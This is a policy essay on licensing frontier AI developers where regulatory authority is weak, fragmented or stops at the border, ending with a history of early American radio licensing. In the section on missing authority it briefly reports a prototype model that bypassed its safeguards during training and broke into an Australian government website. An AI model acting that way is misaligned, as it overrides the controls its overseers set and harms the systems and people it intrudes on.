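# Licensing AI developers where central authority is weak or fragmented

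## What licensing an AI developer means

Proposals to license AI developers would require a company to get a government's permission before it trains or releases a highly capable AI model. Banks, airlines, drug makers and nuclear power stations already work under rules of this kind. The proposals target frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text and other data and can be used for many purposes. American law requires much less. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, three states have enacted statutes on developers' safety plans, but no law yet requires a developer's precautions to be adequate to the risk.

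A licence is permission that the law requires before an activity begins. Acting without one is unlawful, and the body that grants it, the licensor, can refuse it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. People often confuse licences with several similar instruments, so this section applies each of them to an imagined laboratory called Alder. Alder has rented several thousand specialised chips, plans to train a new general-purpose model and hopes to sell access to the model within the year.

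Under a licensing law, Alder may not go ahead until the licensor agrees. Going ahead without that agreement is an offence even if the model never harms anyone. While the licensor does nothing, Alder has to wait.

Under a registration law, Alder tells an authority who it is and what it is doing, and can then proceed without waiting for approval. The authority can punish Alder for filing a false return or failing to file one, but it cannot refuse to register Alder. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a registry of this kind, which Hadfield and two co-authors first proposed in July 2023. Alder would disclose, only to the government, the computing power and data behind its model, the model's size, the tests it has run and what it knows of the risks. It would not have to meet any standard. But commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration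 is valid, so the government could quickly stop a model's deployment by suspending its registration. That power brings the registry much closer to licensing, because the government could remove Alder from the market even though it could not block Alder from entering.

A scheme's name is therefore a poor guide to what it does. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a legal and technical analysis from Stanford by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, cites American pesticide law, where officials weigh costs and benefits before granting "registration", which therefore works as a licence. The paper also warns that even plain registration takes effort to enforce. In one sample of American clinical trials, almost 55 per cent broke federal reporting requirements, and officials were reluctant to punish anyone.

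With certification, an organization, often private, attests that Alder meets a published standard. If Alder fails or never applies, it loses a selling point but can still train and sell models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argues that voluntary certification would be a useful start but probably not enough for frontier models.

In an audit, an outsider examines Alder's systems and records, then reports whether the model performs as Alder claims and whether the company follows the rules. The auditor has no power to stop anything, so an audit matters only if somebody else acts on it.

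Under liability alone, a developer such as Alder can train and sell a model without permission, and anyone the model injures can sue. Smith (2024) explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that support for licensing comes largely from the fear that some harms would be too severe to remedy afterwards. Fining Alder for breaking safety rules has the same weakness, because the regulator acts only after the breach.

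In practice, a licensing scheme includes most other forms of oversight. American arms exporters, for example, generally have to register before they can apply for a licence, and a licensor that wants evidence about Alder will probably ask for an audit.

### What a licence can cover

A government that wants to license Alder still has to decide what needs the licence. Smith divides the making of a frontier model into three stages, each of which could have its own licence: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would apply for a second licence to train a model in one of them and a third to offer the finished model to customers. Alternatively, the government could license the company itself and attach conditions to everything it does. The licensor would have to do quite different work depending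 on which option it chose.

Hardware is probably the easiest to supervise, because large clusters of AI chips are physical, expensive and few, and an inspector can check a building's security without understanding the models inside it. But since that inspection doesn't examine the models, a hardware licence is little evidence of what they can do.

A licensor must decide whether to license a training run before the model exists, so it can judge only Alder's plans, such as its protection against theft and its prior risk assessment. Anderljung and colleagues nonetheless give reasons for licensing at this stage. Thieves can steal a model before its release, developers use models internally and test them on small groups first, and some models may never go on general sale. There are precedents in the United States, where an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test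 it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens have to register, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

A release licence lets the licensor test a finished model, as regulators do with a new drug, but the licensor needs tests it can trust. Smith says the science of evaluating AI models is very much in its infancy and that leading developers still discover new capabilities after release. Timing is critical for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because withdrawing the licence after release does not bring the copies back.

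Licensing the company requires fewer decisions, but the licensor has to assess a whole organisation, including its staff vetting, security and internal controls, and keep that assessment up to date for years. A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham took this approach. It would have created a licensing office for "dominant" platforms, defined by users and sales, and required their executives to certify compliance every year. Guha and colleagues object that OpenAI was relatively obscure until it released ChatGPT, so a test of market size could miss the next company like it.

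### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed licensing AI developers when he testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He first suggested that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities (The Washington Times, 2023). Asked later what rules he would write, he proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences for every project beyond "a certain scale of capabilities" (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*). The agency could be American or global (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). He did not explain in these remarks how anyone would measure the threshold.

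The other witnesses differed, as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing shows. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one used by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. She doubted the need for a new agency and conceded only that some tools might need a licence. Senator Graham, who had nuclear power stations in mind, found her answer hard to understand.

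*Frontier AI Regulation* followed that summer. Its 24 contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it was more cautious than Altman had been. Anderljung and colleagues described increasingly strict measures: voluntary standards and certification, then a supervisory authority with power to fine, and finally a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and potentially to develop one. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches appear inadequate, and feared it could overburden developers of the systems that existed at the time. They declined to say which agency should do this work.

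In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a broader, one-page framework. Its text, in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. An independent oversight body would run the scheme and could audit applicants. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The framework uses "register" in one sentence and "licensing requirements" in the next without distinguishing between them. Blumenthal hoped for a detailed bill by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the framework as a proposal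 when it collected the text a year later.

### What licensing asks of a licensor

Guha and colleagues examined whether these ideas are feasible, and their technical objections concern a licensor's basic need for criteria to grant or refuse a licence. Crash tests work for cars because engineers know roughly how cars crash. A general-purpose model has no set task, so nobody can list in advance the conditions under which it ought to be safe. Developers also change their models constantly, to fix faults or keep up with the world, and some changes alter behaviour substantially. The licensor therefore has to decide which updates require a developer to apply again.

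By October 2022 the FDA had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI, so licensing narrow systems can work. But those devices have a stated medical purpose, and the agency has had to explore approving limited future updates in advance. Its reviews can also be slow. The median review of a standard drug application took about ten months in 2018, which would be a long time to hold back a model that its developer wants to revise several times a year.

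The institutional demands are at least as heavy. A licensor needs people who can set criteria, judge applications and notice breaches, and Guha and colleagues doubt that the government can hire and keep them. They expect the number of models that need a licence to grow as small models catch up with large ones. They also expect evasion, and cite the chip maker Nvidia, which responded to American export limits by designing slower chips that fell just below the limits. Licensing rules would be even harder to enforce against developers abroad.

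Another risk is capture, where the regulated industry comes to steer its regulator. Large companies can afford licensing more easily than small ones, so a licence can protect the firms that already have it. OpenAI's chief executive asked for licensing, which is consistent with this worry but equally consistent with sincere concern about safety. Anderljung and colleagues share the worry and suggest subsidies for smaller developers. It is unclear whether subsidies would be enough, because the median cost of bringing a new drug to market, the closest available analogy, was $985 million in one study cited by Guha and colleagues.

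Carpenter (2024) examines that analogy more closely. He calls the FDA's method "approval regulation", in which the government requires a minimum amount of experimentation and grants a licence based partly or wholly on the results. He identifies four ways in which it fits frontier AI poorly.

- The regulated product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed molecule, whereas a model may be one part of a larger system.
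- The harms are subject to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which means that nobody can put sensible probabilities on them. A trial is designed to measure a risk that somebody has already specified.
- The risks may be transmissible, so that harm need not stop with the person who uses the product.
- Many parties share the work of building, adapting and deploying a model, and no single applicant answers for all of it.

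Carpenter objects to approval regulation "simplistically applied", and he thinks better testing methods and experience with other AI rules could ease some of these problems. His objections apply more strongly to licences for products than to licences for data centres or companies.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Any licensing law has to define who needs a licence, and the usual criterion has been training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* identifies three advantages: compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, it is fairly easy to measure and verify, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that as long as progress came mainly from larger training runs, regulators could see who was advancing by tracking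 chips and energy use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this proxy is failing. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, after an amendment, at a compute cost of at least $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from a different kind of training and from using more computation to answer each question after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

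Counting the operations is also getting harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute that generated artificial training data, or the compute lost in a failed run that had to restart. It is also unclear whether all later use counts as training if a model keeps learning after release. Different states could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to prefer whichever answers kept them under the threshold. A law could instead try to name dangerous capabilities directly, but that would give developers a reason not to look for them.

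They propose regulating the company instead. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on broadly defined AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They think AI developers resemble banks, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, more than drug makers, whose products seldom become more dangerous after leaving the factory. Rules for companies can also address dangers that aren't tied to a particular model, such as a poorly secured algorithm or an employee intent on sabotage. And a developer could report on its riskiest work at regular intervals, so that nobody has to decide when an altered model counts as a new one.

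Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a developer might split itself into several companies, each below the spending limit. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat such companies as one, and that with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, an attempt would be obvious. Having so few firms also makes it much less likely that applications would overwhelm a licensor. The second, more serious objection is that a rule for big spenders will miss dangerous capabilities if they spread to cheap models. They admit that they have no very good answer to this.

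The proposal specifies which companies are covered but not what they must do, which could range from publishing information to holding an operating licence like a nuclear plant's. It makes coverage much easier for an ordinary official to determine, because the official can read a company's accounts, but judging whether the company is safe takes as much expertise as before.

Smith considers three agencies that could supply that expertise: the Department of Commerce, which has experience of export controls on chips; the Department of Energy, which has national laboratories; and a new agency. Any of them would need technical staff, money, computing resources and, above all, speed. According to the law firm Pillsbury, several senators at the May 2023 hearing favoured a new federal body. Blumenthal and Hawley were willing to consider sharing enforcement with state attorneys general, but a single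 body would still issue the licence. All these schemes for licensing frontier developers assume a capable central agency. Their proponents worried a good deal about how to staff it, but took for granted that it would have the legal power to refuse a licence and that no rival authority could overrule its decision.

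## How authority can be missing, and what that does to a licence

Governments often lack some of the authority that these proposals assume. A licensor may have no legal power to refuse an application, or may have the power but not the means to use it. Several licensors may share the power, with none able to overrule the others. Even a strong licensor's power normally stops at the border. One government can have several of these problems at once, but each weakens a licence in a different way.

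### Four kinds of missing authority

If a licensor has no legal power to refuse, a developer gets its licence however alarming its application is, so the licence is in effect a registration. The American official who licensed radio stations before 1927 was in roughly this position.

A court can also take away a licensor's authority. In the United States, a developer might argue that a language model's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that the government may not require permission for it in advance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that licensing modelled on the systems for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors would survive a challenge. It reasons that developers would know before they started work that they had to make a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. It adds that even if the First Amendment covers language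 models, the licensing procedure would protect a developer who objected to a decision. This seems plausible, but Congress has passed no such law, so no court has ruled on one.

Other licensors can legally refuse a licence but cannot find or punish a company that goes ahead without one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from Indian data protection law, with illustrative figures. A company saves 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million) by ignoring the rules. If it suffers a breach and the regulator punishes it, it pays the maximum penalty of 250 crore and loses another 100 crore through damage to its reputation. Complying is cheaper once the combined chance of breach and punishment exceeds 2.9 per cent. The penalty is therefore easily large enough, and deterrence depends on whether the regulator can detect violations. If it has too few staff to do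 so, companies will break even a well-drafted law.

Authority is fragmented when several bodies each hold part of it and none can make decisions for all of them. This is a particular risk with AI because a single system may process personal data, generate content and draw on copyrighted work. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out that one violation can then fall under several laws, each with its own enforcement authority, and that it may be unclear whom a company should report to. Licensing can add to the confusion. In 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended requiring an infrastructure licence for large data centres and similar facilities. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee left open who would issue the licence and how it would fit with planning approvals. Unless somebody settles how the two fit together, a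 company could hold the licence and still be unable to build.

The last problem is that a domestic regulator has direct authority only over the developers and users inside its territory, as *Beyond Training* (2026) notes. In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and broke into an Australian government health-statistics website. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it emailed a generic inbox that staff check once a day. An Australian law against training such a model without a licence would have had little direct force in a laboratory overseas.

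### The argument for a single authority

The argument for the single agency that the 2023 proposals assumed has four premises.

1. A developer takes a licence only if going without one would cost it more.
2. Going without one costs more only if a government punishes those who do.
3. A government can punish them only if it can find them, reach them and collect the penalty.
4. Where several bodies grant licences and none is supreme, a developer refused by one will go to another, so the most lenient body sets the standard for all.

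If all of this is true, licensing needs a single authority with the power to refuse, the means to punish and no rival.

Developers can be expected to compare costs. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an economic analysis of law enforcement, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Some developers would no doubt apply for a licence out of conscience or on their lawyers' advice. A government cannot rely on that when it writes a licensing law, because the developers who worry it most are probably the least inclined to volunteer.

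The claim that only governments can penalise developers for going without a licence is much weaker. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) presents a mathematical model of a legal order with no police and no enforceable court judgments. A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and sometimes has a chance to cheat one of them. The buyers can penalise the seller only by refusing to buy for a while.

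For example, suppose the price is 100, the seller saves 55 by cheating, and an honest sale earns it 45. The seller values the next period's profits at 90 per cent of today's. If only the cheated buyer walks away for one period, the seller loses 0.9 × 45, or about 40, which is less than the 55 it saved, so cheating pays. If both buyers walk away, it loses 81, and cheating does not pay.

A boycott in this model deters only if both buyers join, and neither will join without expecting the other to. But buyers judge conduct differently. One may regard a late delivery as a breach of contract and the other as an ordinary delay. Hadfield and Weingast's solution is an institution that classifies conduct as wrongful or not, using public reasoning that everyone can follow. It might be a court, a merchants' guild or the elders of a village, and it needs no power to punish anyone. But its rules have to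 be general, stable, impersonal and open to new kinds of complaint, or the buyers will stop expecting to gain from upholding them. Hadfield and Weingast cite medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California among the places that apparently kept a legal order without a central enforcer.

This suggests that licensing needs a single answer to whether a developer holds a valid licence, but many different people can act on that answer. Buyers can refuse to buy from an unlicensed developer, banks can refuse to lend to it, and cloud companies can refuse to rent it chips.

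The market for AI only partly matches the model. Everyone in the model can see what the seller did, whereas a developer can train an AI system in secret. The model's buyers also punish wrongs that they might suffer themselves. If an unlicensed AI system mainly endangers strangers, its customers have less reason to give it up, and may even prefer it because it is cheaper. A law can give them a reason by requiring buyers to check, as the registry that Hadfield later helped to propose would do. The government then has to police the buyers, but this is often easier than policing the developer because the buyers are inside the country.

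### When a developer takes the licence

Fines and lost business can be put on the same scale. A developer that cares only about money takes the licence when

c ≤ pS + aM

Here c is the cost of the licence to the developer, including fees, delay and any precautions the licensor demands. An unlicensed developer is one whose work legally requires a licence it does not have. The chance that the authorities catch and sanction such a developer is p, and S is the sanction they can collect. M is the value to the developer of the markets and inputs it uses, and a is the share of M closed to unlicensed developers.

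The term pS comes from Becker's approach. aM covers boycotts of the kind Hadfield and Weingast describe, along with any refusal to deal that the law requires. M should be measured in profits, since a developer that loses a customer also saves the cost of serving it.

Two invented cases show how differently the condition can turn out. In the first, a large laboratory would have to spend $200 million on a licence. Its markets and inputs are worth $20 billion to it, and without a licence it would lose half of that, or $10 billion. This is fifty times the cost of the licence, so the laboratory applies even if p is zero and nobody would ever fine it. Closing 1 per cent of its markets and inputs to unlicensed developers would be enough to match the cost of the licence.

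A small developer would have to spend only $2 million to get a licence. Without one, it faces a 5 per cent chance of a $5 million sanction, an expected cost of $250,000. It gives its model away and owns its chips, so it has no sales or chip supply to lose, and *a* is zero. It does not apply, because the licence would cost more than the expected sanction.

A bigger fine may not deter the small developer. With a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the fine would have to reach $40 million, and a company with $5 million in the bank cannot pay that. The government could instead raise the chance to 40 per cent, but that would take many investigators. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think changing the probability of punishment deters more than changing its severity. The condition treats the two as equally effective, so if they are right, it overstates how well large fines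 deter.

Catching an AI developer may also be harder than catching most offenders. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) observes that responsibility for a model's risks is spread across its designers, its data suppliers, the firms that build it into products and the firms that deploy it. Each can blame the others, which complicates enforcement.

It may be more promising to make the licence a condition of getting something the small developer needs. Suppose that it rents its computing power after all, and that its access to chips and customers is worth $10 million. If going unlicensed meant losing 17.5 per cent of that value, the licence would be worth taking, even with the same fine and the same chance of being caught. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a version of this for the largest developers, in which governments would make access to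 the latest AI chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. The chips are scarce enough for that to matter. But the scheme would need a government that can control the chip suppliers, instead of one that can control the developers. That is a real gain where there are few suppliers, but a much smaller one where chips are easy to resell.

The same reasoning makes borders less of a problem. A country cannot easily punish a foreign developer, so pS is small, but it can close its own market. Australia's response to the OpenAI incident relies partly on this power. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that on 10 November 2026 the government announced mandatory safety duties for frontier AI companies that wish to operate in the country. The announcement gave no starting date and no thresholds for which companies the duties would cover.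 It did not propose a licence, but a country could also enforce a licence by closing its market.

Australia also intends to toughen its penalties. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that the government accepted a review's advice to change the criminal law, including by creating an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. How much of any fine Australia could collect would depend on what the company owns there. OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre outside Sydney, so it may have more to lose in Australia than a developer that only has customers there.

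Small countries have less leverage over a laboratory because their markets are smaller. If a country accounts for 1 per cent of the large laboratory's $20 billion, shutting the laboratory out costs it $200 million, which only just matches the cost of the licence in the example. If the country accounts for less, or demands more expensive precautions, the laboratory will do better to leave. The population then loses the product and may still be in danger, because a model trained elsewhere can break into the country's websites.

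### Taking a licence without obeying it

The condition predicts which developers take a licence, but not which of them keep to its terms. A loosely licensed developer holds a valid licence whose conditions are lenient or unenforced. It is acting lawfully, at least in holding the licence, but its models may be no safer than an unlicensed developer's.

Weak authority tends to produce developers of this kind. If a licensor cannot refuse anyone, getting a licence takes little more than filling in a form. Nearly every developer then applies, and the licensor can truthfully report that nearly the whole industry is licensed.

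Closing markets to unlicensed developers does not solve this, because it makes a licence valuable whether or not its holder takes the required precautions. Suppose that $195 million of the large laboratory's $200 million would go on safety precautions and the other $5 million on paperwork. Once it has the licence, it can save $195 million by neglecting the precautions. It would lose $10 billion only if the licensor found out and withdrew the licence. If nothing else deters it, it will keep up the precautions only if it thinks the chance of being caught and losing the licence is at least 1.95 per cent.

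A licensor with a modest team of inspectors could probably manage 2 per cent, but only if it can withdraw a licence. The argument for a single authority is therefore partly right about large developers. Customers and suppliers can do much of the punishing, but somebody has to be able to check the precautions and take the licence away. This doesn't settle whether only one body should have that power.

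### One approval or all of them

Where rival licensors can each license a developer, the standard it must meet depends on how many approvals the law requires. Under a one-approval rule, a licence from any one of them is enough to operate everywhere, so developers may seek out the most lenient licensor, which then tends to set the standard. Under an all-approvals rule, a developer needs a licence from every licensor concerned, so the strictest sets the standard.

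*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how organisations combine fallible judgments. People who assess projects sometimes reject good ones and sometimes accept bad ones, and the way an organisation connects its assessors affects how often it makes each mistake. The paper compares hierarchies, where a project has to pass each level in turn, with polyarchies, where separate units can each accept a project that another has turned down. It is about economic organisations in general, but the analysis also applies to licensors.

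Suppose five licensors each misjudge 10 per cent of safe applicants and 10 per cent of dangerous ones, and that their errors are independent. If a dangerous developer applies to all five, the chance that they all refuse is 0.9 to the power of five, or about 59 per cent. In the other 41 per cent of cases at least one approves, and the developer gets a licence if only one approval is required. If all five must approve, a safe developer is refused about 41 per cent of the time, because it needs five correct decisions.

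| Who decides | Dangerous applicant approved | Safe applicant refused |
|---|---|---|
| One licensor alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Which rule is better depends on how common dangerous applicants are and how much harm each mistake does. If one applicant in a hundred is dangerous, the all-approvals rule does less harm than the one-approval rule only when approving a dangerous developer is more than 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one. People who fear a catastrophe will find that easy to believe, but those who think of licensing mainly as a burden on useful products will not.

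A majority rule does much better than either on these numbers, and better than a single licensor. Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) works out how much agreement a committee should require, given the two kinds of mistake and the expense of extra evaluations. Five licensors are expensive because each needs staff who can judge a frontier model, and even one such team may be hard to hire. Expertise can partly offset this, since agencies that already oversee medicine or finance know things about those fields that a single new body would have to learn.

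The figures in the table also depend heavily on the licensors making errors independently. Real licensors might use the same tests, read the same documents from the developer and consult the same few experts. If all five always made the same errors, every rule in the table would give the same result as one licensor alone. The one-approval rule would improve, approving 10 per cent of dangerous applicants instead of 41 per cent. The all-approvals rule would lose most of its protection, because the chance of approving a dangerous applicant would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. A government that relies on several approvals for safety therefore needs licensors who test in different ways, even though developers would find a common test much more convenient.

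Developers can also choose where to apply. Suppose that one of the five licensors approves 60 per cent of dangerous applicants while the other four still approve 10 per cent. If one approval is enough, a dangerous developer that knows this applies to the lenient licensor first and has a 60 per cent chance of not needing the others. If it tries all five, its chance of getting a licence is about 74 per cent. If all five must approve, the lenient licensor makes little difference, because the developer still needs approval from the other four.

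The European Union's AI Act may provide a mild test of this. EU member states run regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try out systems under official supervision, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that some developers may be drawn to the sandboxes that seem less stringent. This is a prediction so far, and a place in a sandbox is worth less than a licence to operate everywhere. With more at stake, a country might relax its rules to attract developers, and private assessors might do the same to win clients, so the lenient licensor's error rate might rise above 60 per cent.

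An all-approvals rule prevents this kind of shopping but raises the cost of compliance. If each of five licences costs as much as the single one did, the large laboratory pays $1 billion, still far less than the $10 billion it would otherwise lose. The small developer that rents its computing power would have to pay $10 million. It was willing to pay $2 million for one licence but would not pay for five, so a rule meant to be stricter leaves it unlicensed. Licensors could reduce the added cost by sharing paperwork and test results, although sharing test results would make them more likely to make the same errors.

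These rules require everyone to agree on how approvals are counted, which a statute or treaty could set, but they don't require one licensor to be supreme. Where authority is fragmented, that agreement is often missing. If two agencies each claim that their own refusal is final, a cloud company deciding whether to rent chips to the developer cannot tell whether the developer is licensed.

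## American radio from 1912 to 1927: a licensor that could not refuse

Between 1912 and 1927, American radio stations needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, who had little or no legal power to refuse one. For several years he kept order on the air anyway, until one company challenged him in court.

Congress created the licence in the Radio Act of 1912, when radio mostly carried Morse code. *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois decision that undid the system, sets out the Act's main provisions. Anyone who sent radio signals across state lines needed a licence, and transmitting without one was a misdemeanour. The fine was $500, according to *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*, Bethel University's teaching notes on the early radio cases. Only American citizens and companies could hold a licence, which had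 to state the station's wavelengths and operating hours.

The Act gave the Secretary no grounds for refusing a qualified applicant and no rule for choosing between two station owners who wanted the same wavelength at the same time. It let each station designate its own normal wavelength, as long as it was outside the range of 600 to 1,600 metres.

These gaps became serious when stations began to broadcast speech and music to the public. In November 1920 KDKA, a Pittsburgh station, made what most historians regard as the first commercial broadcast. From December 1921 the Commerce Department put nearly all broadcasters on a single wavelength of 360 metres, with a second one for market and weather reports. The department's list of 10 March 1922 had 67 broadcasting stations, but six months later there were more than 500, according to Early Radio History. That spring a conference on radio telephony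 had asked Congress to give the Secretary "adequate" legal powers, as the Radio Service Bulletin (1922) reported, but Congress took five years to do so.

### Hoover's informal rationing

In 1921 the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, refused to renew the licence of the Intercity Radio Company in New York because he could not find a wavelength for it that would not interfere with other stations. Intercity sued, and a court ordered him to issue the licence. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co* (1923). The judges reasoned that Congress had wanted to reduce interference, not to prevent it altogether. They also relied on the chairman of the Senate's commerce committee, who had said that issuing licences was compulsory. Later courts read the decision to mean that Hoover could not refuse a licence but could still assign a frequency.

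Hoover had to license everybody, but he still had considerable power because he could decide which stations got a clear wavelength and which had to share a crowded one for a few hours a week. He issued licences for only 90 days at a time. He also held annual conferences of manufacturers and broadcasters, whose recommendations gave his decisions a legitimacy that the Act did not. He was on good terms with the large commercial stations, which had good reason to cooperate because established stations gain from any system that keeps newcomers off their wavelengths.

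In November 1925 Hoover told the fourth of these conferences that no channels were left. A newcomer could still get on the air by buying an existing station and asking the department to transfer its licence. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, report that such purchases had become commonplace and that the department usually approved them with little debate. Licences therefore had a market price before Congress had given anyone the power to refuse one. The department's solicitor, Stephen Davis, told a Senate committee in January 1926 that a licence attached to the station, not to its owner, because otherwise a broadcaster who died or went bankrupt would leave only scrap. Senator James Couzens of Michigan replied that a rich buyer could acquire every station in a city this way.

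### Zenith and the Donovan opinion

The Zenith Radio Corporation ran station WJAZ at Mount Prospect, near Chicago. Its licence of September 1925 let it broadcast on 332.4 metres between ten and midnight on Thursdays, and only when General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. In December Zenith broadcast outside these terms, and the government prosecuted. The company did not dispute the facts.

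Judge Wilkerson ruled for Zenith on 16 April 1926. The Act required a licence to state the station's hours, but it did not specify how the Secretary should set them or choose between rival claims to the same hours. The Act was also a criminal statute, and a court will not convict someone under an ambiguous criminal statute. As a result, the Secretary could not impose any conditions beyond those Congress had written into the Act, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*.

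Hoover now had two rulings that were hard to reconcile, since the Intercity judges had assumed that he could assign wavelengths. His department asked the Attorney General what powers it had. *A request for decision on radio law* (1926), a notice in an electrical engineers' journal, called the right to assign or deny particular wavelengths "the key to the whole regulation". William Donovan, the acting Attorney General, answered on 8 July 1926 that the Secretary could not assign wavelengths, limit a station's power, fix its hours or issue licences for a limited time, but still had to license every qualified applicant. Operating a station without a licence remained an offence, but the licence had in effect become a registration.

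Hoover's rationing had lasted about three years after the Intercity ruling. It suited stations with good wavelengths, which gave up little by obeying. Zenith, however, would have lost almost all its airtime by obeying, and the fine for disobeying was small. As channels ran out, Hoover had less to offer each new station, so sooner or later somebody was likely to find a lawsuit worthwhile. After one successful challenge, even stations that had been content to keep to their wavelengths could no longer expect their neighbours to do the same.

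The three years are a poor guide to how long another informal system would last. Intercity had shown in 1923 that Hoover's legal position was weak, and a quicker or angrier competitor could have brought the second case much sooner. The way the system failed is more instructive, because most broadcasters complied with Hoover until a court, and then the government's own lawyer, said they did not have to.

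### The breakdown of 1926 and 1927

Radio was crowded before the Donovan opinion. In a speech printed that April in Stevensons (1926), a radio publication, the speaker complained that 536 stations were sharing 89 wavelengths and had made a large part of the broadcasting band almost unusable. There were about six stations to a wavelength, which can work only if they are far apart or take turns. When a new regulator took over in March 1927, there were 732 stations, or about eight to a wavelength.

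Orestes Caldwell, a member of the new regulator, put the number of new stations at 250. The two totals differ by only 196, perhaps because some older stations had closed. Radio Broadcast (1927), a trade magazine, counted 150 stations that had raised their power and 104 older ones that had changed wavelength. It also listed 280 plans for further stations.

The first annual report of the new regulator, the Federal Radio Commission (1927), explained why these moves did so much harm. The Commerce Department had spaced its channels 10 kilocycles (now called kilohertz) apart, because two signals closer together than that produce an audible whistle in the receiver. It had kept stations in the same city 50 kilocycles apart. After the Donovan opinion, 129 stations settled in the gaps between channels, where each one interfered with the channels above and below as well as with its own listeners' reception.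 Stations in the same city were sometimes only 2 kilocycles apart. Caldwell compared the sound of a radio set to "a peanut roaster with assorted whistles". Some older stations also increased their power five to ten times and drowned out distant stations that they had never interfered with before.

Forty-one American stations also moved onto, or too close to, six wavelengths that an informal agreement had reserved for Canada. They stayed there even after the government warned them repeatedly and members of the Cabinet appealed to them in person.

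The commission and the trade magazine both wanted stronger regulation, so they had some reason to make the breakdown sound as bad as possible. But their own figures also show that a minority of stations caused it. Even if all 150 stations that raised their power were older ones, and none of them was among the 104 that changed wavelength, fewer than half of the 536 stations of April 1926 had done either. The rest apparently kept the same power and wavelength, but their listeners still heard the whistling.

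### Oak Leaves: protection without a licensor

One of the stations that suffered was the *Chicago Tribune*'s WGN. It had been broadcasting on 302.8 metres without trouble until a competitor moved to within 50 kilocycles of it in 1926. The Commerce Department could not have helped by then, so the Tribune instead asked an Illinois state court to order the competitor away from WGN's frequency.

According to CaseBriefsCo's summary, *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, the Tribune argued that it had used the wavelength first and for some time, that it had spent money on the station, and that the public knew where to find it on the dial. These arguments resemble those of a settler who has fenced and farmed unclaimed land. On 17 November 1926 the court accepted them for the time being and ordered the newcomer to keep 50 kilocycles away until it could decide the case fully.

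This was an alternative to licensing. Officials did not have to choose between applicants, because the first user had the better claim. They also did not need inspectors to detect violations, because the Tribune could hear the interference and had good reason to complain. Radio Broadcast welcomed the decision and expected others like it. The magazine had already urged Congress to give priority to stations that had stayed on their assigned frequencies, which would have left the wavelength jumpers with nothing.

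It is much less clear that such orders could have ended interference across the whole band. Oak Leaves was a temporary order from one state trial court, and interference often crossed state lines. The rule also settles a dispute most easily when one newcomer disturbs one established station. With eight stations to a wavelength, many stations had several neighbours, each with a different starting date and power, and someone would have had to bring a case about each neighbour.

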